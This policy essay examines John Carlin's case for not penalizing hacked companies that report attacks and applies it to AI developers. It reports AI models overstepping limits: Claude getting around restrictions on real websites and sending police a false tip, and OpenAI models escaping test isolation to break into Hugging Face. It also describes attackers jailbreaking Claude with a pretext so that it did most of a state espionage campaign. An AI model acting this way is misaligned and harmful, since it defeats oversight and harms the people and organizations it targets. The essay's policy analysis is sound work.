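In R Street Institute's *Coalition letter to White House and Congress on cyber security*, a group of organizations urged Congress in 2015 to reject the law's final text, which they said had come out of secret negotiations between the intelligence committees. Privacy advocates feared that companies would hand customers' personal data to the government in the name of security. Officials at all seven agencies in the IC OIG review said they knew of no harm to privacy or civil liberties in 2023 and 2024, and none had received a notice about a failure to remove personal data. That is somewhat reassuring, but people whose data an agency received would seldom know to complain.

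A more basic objection to Carlin's principle is that when a company loses its customers' data, much of the harm falls on the customers. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security, and fines and lawsuits help to correct this. The argument also holds for attacks by state hackers, who can break into careful companies but can also get in through a known flaw that a company has left open for a year.

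Carlin's remarks at the RSA conference offer a partial answer, that companies already have a strong incentive because a state attack can shut down their business. This argument is strongest for destructive attacks like the one on Sony and weaker for espionage such as Salt Typhoon, where much of the harm fell on the telephone companies' customers.

The Justice Department acted on the accountability argument while Carlin was there. In October 2021 Monaco, then his immediate superior, announced the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. It uses the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment. The initiative covers contractors that knowingly sell deficient security, misrepresent their security practices, or break a duty to monitor and report incidents, but not those that have merely been hacked.

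Two companies settled early cases before Carlin left in September 2022. Comprehensive Health Services, a medical contractor, paid $930,000 to settle claims, including that it had failed to tell the State Department that it had not kept some patient records on a secure system. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million over allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with security requirements. Neither company admitted liability.

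The initiative may even encourage contractors to report breaches. Monaco said companies had kept quiet because they wrongly thought hiding a breach was less risky than disclosing it. Penalizing silence gives them more reason to disclose, provided they can expect better treatment if they do.

Victim and culprit are harder to tell apart in the SEC's case against SolarWinds. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's software, which as many as 18,000 customers downloaded. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about weak security before the attack and played down the attack afterward. The suit against Brown was an example of the personal risk that Aspen's 2023 report on security chiefs had described.

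In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the claims about what SolarWinds said after discovering the attack. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website had been false for years beforehand. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

The judge's ruling distinguishes two kinds of penalty that the phrase "punish the victim" covers. Penalizing a company for imperfect statements in the first days of a crisis could discourage the next one from speaking up. A penalty for lying about its security years earlier has much less effect on that decision, and it protects customers who relied on the lie. Companies may still hesitate to report an attack, though, because the investigation could expose the old lie. Haugh's proposal would partly address this by limiting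 how regulators use the report while leaving them free to build a case from other evidence.

### Carlin's view in office and his interest now

Carlin has supported cooperation between government and industry since at least his 2015 speeches. It is less clear whether he also objected, while in office, to other agencies punishing companies that had been attacked. He was a senior official when the department started the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, but his role in it is not known. Supporting it would not contradict what he said in 2025, since someone can want to help companies that report attacks and also penalize those that deceive the government.

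His professional position has changed more clearly. By September 2025 he chaired his firm's cybersecurity and data protection practice, according to Paul, Weiss' *John Carlin Discusses Public-Private Collaboration to Counter Cyber Threats* (2025). His clients have an interest in leniency that he doesn't entirely share, because aggressive enforcement also creates work for defense lawyers.

Officials without such clients share at least part of the concern. Nick Andersen, then CISA's senior cybersecurity official, told the same Cipher Brief conference that his agency's work becomes much harder if it cannot assure companies that sharing information will not expose them to "regulatory or legal risk". Andersen was arguing to renew the 2015 sharing law, which his agency relies on, and did not make Carlin's broader claim about how the government should treat a company after a breach.

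## Applying the argument to AI developers

Carlin made his argument about companies like Westinghouse and Sony, which had been hacked, held the evidence and needed the government to respond. An AI developer can end up in the same position, but it can also discover that a foreign state is using its model to attack someone else, or build a model that finds software flaws faster than anyone can fix them. Carlin's argument fits some of these situations much better than others.

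### A target of theft

Carlin's argument fits AI developers most closely when a state breaks into a developer's network to copy its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The developer has the logs, and the government may be able to match them with evidence from other intrusions, as it did for Sony. But the damage is harder to contain than with most trade secrets, because anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, while a rival that steals a pipe design still has to build the plant. A quick report may help the government identify the thief and warn other developers, but it cannot get the weights back. If the thief uses the model to attack others, much of the harm falls on them rather than the company, which strengthens the case for holding careless developers to account.

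Carlin has advised one AI developer, OpenAI. In May 2024 its board set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. OpenAI (2024) announced that it would "retain and consult with" outside experts to support the work, including Carlin and Rob Joyce, another former cybersecurity official. Neither man joined the committee, and Carlin's advice is not public.

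The review ended that September. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it would divide up internal access to information more finely and hire more people for its round-the-clock security teams. It was also "carefully evaluating" an ISAC through which AI developers could exchange threat information. OpenAI did not say whose idea the ISAC was or mention Carlin.

OpenAI does not appear to have founded such a center, but developers have something similar in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *FMF Information Sharing* describes a voluntary agreement, signed by the members in March 2025, to tell each other about flaws in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported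 that members had since exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but gave no figures. It listed channels to governments as future work, so the agreement does not bring developers' evidence to the FBI.

The Trump administration promised its own AI information-sharing center in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Cyber Director's office. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters in February 2026 that the plan was still "a pre-decisional memo" with no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies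 already had and to keep the industry from setting up a parallel group later. By then the Frontier Model Forum's agreement was almost a year old. Meanwhile, the information technology industry's ISAC had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing centers could do this work.

The administration does not appear to have launched the center since. An audit by the Wilson Center think tank, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), found that agencies had completed or started 70 of the plan's 103 recommendations by late August, but it did not discuss the center. A developer that discovers a theft can still call the FBI, as Sony did, but it lacks the standing arrangement with agencies that the Aspen group called for in 2018.

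Another proposal would give developers more help from the government. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants the government to declare AI critical infrastructure. The new sector would include model weights, chips and data centers, with CISA as the lead agency. Companies with that status can get free help after an incident and threat intelligence tailored to them, so developers would get something in return for the information they share. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead. CISA's position has not looked strong since then, as Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found the agency missing from public discussion of the administration's new task force on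 AI.

Data centers also face physical attack, and Iranian drones have already hit some that Amazon owns. The claim that companies see attacks first is not very relevant here, because the government can learn of a drone strike without a company's report. Military intelligence is also likely to be better evidence of who launched the drone than anything on the company's servers.

Carlin does not appear to have spoken publicly about securing either model weights or data centers. His advice to OpenAI may have covered both.

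### A witness to attacks on others

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into some of them. Paul, Weiss described the campaign in a memo to clients. The memo has no named authors, so it is evidence of the firm's view, but not necessarily Carlin's.

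The human operators chose the targets. They got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that they worked for a cybersecurity firm testing defenses. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the main decisions, such as when to begin a real break-in and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In key phases the operators worked for at most 20 minutes while Claude ran for several hours. Claude also made some things up, which caused problems for the attackers.

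A bank among the targets might have noticed someone scanning its network or logging in with a stolen password, but it could not have seen the cover story, the division of labor between the operators and Claude, or the attacks on the other organizations. Anthropic could see all of this in its own records, and it banned the accounts and notified the authorities and industry partners.

*Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), builds on the fact that Anthropic could catch the campaign only because it ran on Anthropic's platform, where staff watch for misuse. The article adds that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack relied on new AI capabilities. If attackers run an openly available model on their own computers, its developer cannot see the attack,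 so AI developers can provide good evidence about only some attacks.

A witness also has different reasons to report than a victim does. The developer has lost no data and does not need the FBI's help to recover. If it reports the attack, it admits that attackers got past its safeguards, and it may have to hand over records of what its customers typed. Anthropic reported the campaign anyway and publicized it, but a developer with weaker monitoring or more cautious lawyers might not.

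The government may not rely on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. The Paul, Weiss memo warned them to expect the United States and its allies to use American dominance in AI to watch for foreign and criminal threats. It advised them to learn the surveillance laws that officials would rely on. This differs from the cooperation Carlin usually describes, in which the company chooses to contact the government.

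It is uncertain whether the 2015 sharing law protects a developer that volunteers information. The internet addresses and attack code from the Claude campaign easily fit the law's definition of a threat indicator. The cover story is a harder case because the law covers methods of defeating a security control, and a model's training to refuse harmful requests may not count as a "security control" in the sense Congress had in mind in 2015. The Department of Homeland Security updated its guidance on the law in November 2025 without mentioning AI, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance co-wrote that article with two others.

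Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits the law even less well. Its signs include unusual query patterns and many accounts that appear to work together to extract answers. But the people doing it may have paid for every query and not broken into any system. The statute's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and a breach of terms may be the developer's main complaint. A lawyer could reply that this exclusion does not apply to business customers, or that opening accounts under false names amounts to unauthorized access. Both arguments are reasonable, but a cautious general counsel would probably not want to be the first to try them in court.

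Daniel and the other CNAS authors want Congress to explicitly protect the sharing of signs of distillation. Congress would have to draft this protection carefully, because rival developers who exchange lists of suspicious customers come close to deciding together who may buy from them. Some customers on those lists will be researchers or legitimate competitors.

Developers also worry that a voluntary warning could turn into a legal obligation. At a government workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) advised against sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger a duty to report. The forum represents the companies that would have this duty, but its advice resembles Haugh's request for limits on what regulators can do with shared information. The White House task force discussed related questions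 on November 12 but adopted no rule. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters, members considered standards for how developers report safety incidents, and ways for banks and energy companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

### The maker of a tool that finds flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic said the model could help an ordinary person find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

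Carlin's public response focused mostly on repairs. In Paul, Weiss' *New Cybersecurity Framework Necessary to Combat AI-Driven Attacks, John Carlin Tells CNBC* (2026), he called for a new framework that could fix flaws at scale. He said Fortune 500 companies had the resources to respond, but asked how small and medium-sized businesses would get systems that "even can be patched" before the attacks came. Twelve days later he warned about old equipment and software that can no longer be patched. Paul, Weiss' *John Carlin Discusses Anthropic's Mythos with Cybersecurity Law Report* (2026) quotes him saying that criminals with such a tool would not need to be efficient or pick the biggest target, and that they could attack "thousands and thousands of points at once".

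The three-step argument is of little help with this. When a model finds a flaw, there is no intruder to identify or indict. The software's maker needs the information most because it can write the fix, and until it does, anyone else who learns of the flaw could leak it. If a small clinic depends on software whose maker has gone out of business, sharing information will not produce a fix, and the clinic will need money for a new system.

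The government has since built part of what Carlin asked for, although nothing suggests that he prompted it. On July 14, 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a software-flaw clearinghouse that President Trump had ordered in June (White House, 2026). It brings together AI developers and companies that run essential services to share the flaws they find and avoid duplicating work, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The law firm Steptoe adds that anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they wish, through a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. Steptoe also says companies still have to settle questions such as who may report on their behalf and how to preserve attorney-client privilege. Gold Eagle should help where a fix is possible, but it does not obviously help a business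 that cannot afford to replace outdated equipment.

A dispute the previous month had damaged trust between developers and the government. According to *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, on June 12. The Wilson Center describes the measure as a temporary export control that limited access for non-US persons and followed warnings from Anthropic's partners about jailbreaks. Anthropic disputed the decision and called the jailbreak narrow. It restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government.

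The dispute gives AI developers a fear of punishment similar to the one Carlin describes. They may hesitate to discuss a weakness in their safeguards if the government might respond by taking their product off the market. Hersman, a former defense official, proposes a center where developers and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information, with a firewall to keep it from being used to punish companies. That might encourage candor, but if a jailbreak made a model dangerous, officials could hardly ignore it just because they had learned of it through the center.

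Attribution becomes relevant again once attackers use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Carlin discussed this in *Moltbook, Part 2*, a March 2026 Paul, Weiss podcast about Moltbook, a social network for agents. Security researchers had found a flaw in the network that exposed more than a million credentials and let anyone post as an agent. Carlin says that if investigators cannot tell who is behind an agent, or whether it is acting on a person's orders, "you're flying blind". He wants platforms to verify the identity of agents. Until they do, a victim could report an attack at once and give the FBI excellent logs that lead only to an agent with no known owner. The developer whose model powers the agent may be the only company with a record of who was paying for it.

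### Weaknesses in cryptography

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. Carlin is not known to have commented on this, so the case tests his reasoning on a problem he did not have in mind.

Anthropic had published earlier findings openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, released in July 2026, describes an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

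The companies handled the later findings differently. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public, and they announced no pause in their research. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

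Carlin's first premise holds up well. Private companies made the discoveries, and unless the NSA had secretly found the same weaknesses, the government needed to hear about them. His second premise, that the government has the means to act, is only partly true here. Officials can set standards and order agencies to change their systems, but banks, software makers and phone companies have to replace their own cryptography, which can take years. During that time, details of an unrepaired weakness become more dangerous as they spread, so secrecy matters much more than it does with ordinary threat information, such as an attacker's internet address, which defenders benefit from sharing widely.

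A developer and the government may also want different things. When Sony called the FBI, both wanted the intruders out. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, so an unpublished weakness could be valuable to it. There is no public evidence that the agency intends to exploit these findings, but a developer has less reason than an ordinary victim to assume that reporting a weakness will get it fixed.

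The reported request for a pause also shows how a report can harm a company even if nobody wants to punish it. The NSA had an understandable reason to ask, since each new discovery is another secret someone could steal. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would leave American defenders knowing less without delaying foreign attackers for long.

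### When the developer's own model causes the harm

In his principle about victims, Carlin assumes that a foreign state has attacked the company. In some AI incidents, no foreign state is involved and the developer is not the victim.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay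 in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

OpenAI had a more serious incident the same month. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face separately described an intrusion by an AI agent that reached some internal datasets and service credentials. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Although OpenAI did not intend the intrusion, it was responsible for the models that carried it out.

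Some of Carlin's reasoning still applies here. The developer has the best record of what its model did and may be slower to share that record if it expects a penalty. But leniency is harder to justify when the developer chose to run the test and decided how to isolate the model. The government also has less to offer in return, because nobody needs secret intelligence to identify whose model it was.

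The Justice Department's approach to contractors is probably a better guide than the idea of protecting victims. Under the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, a contractor can face a claim for knowingly breaking a duty to report, but not merely for being hacked. A similar rule for AI developers could limit how regulators use a prompt report while still letting them penalize a developer that knowingly delayed reporting. It would not fully settle the Philadelphia case, where part of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic had noticed the tip. Regulators would also have to decide how closely a developer must watch its own models.
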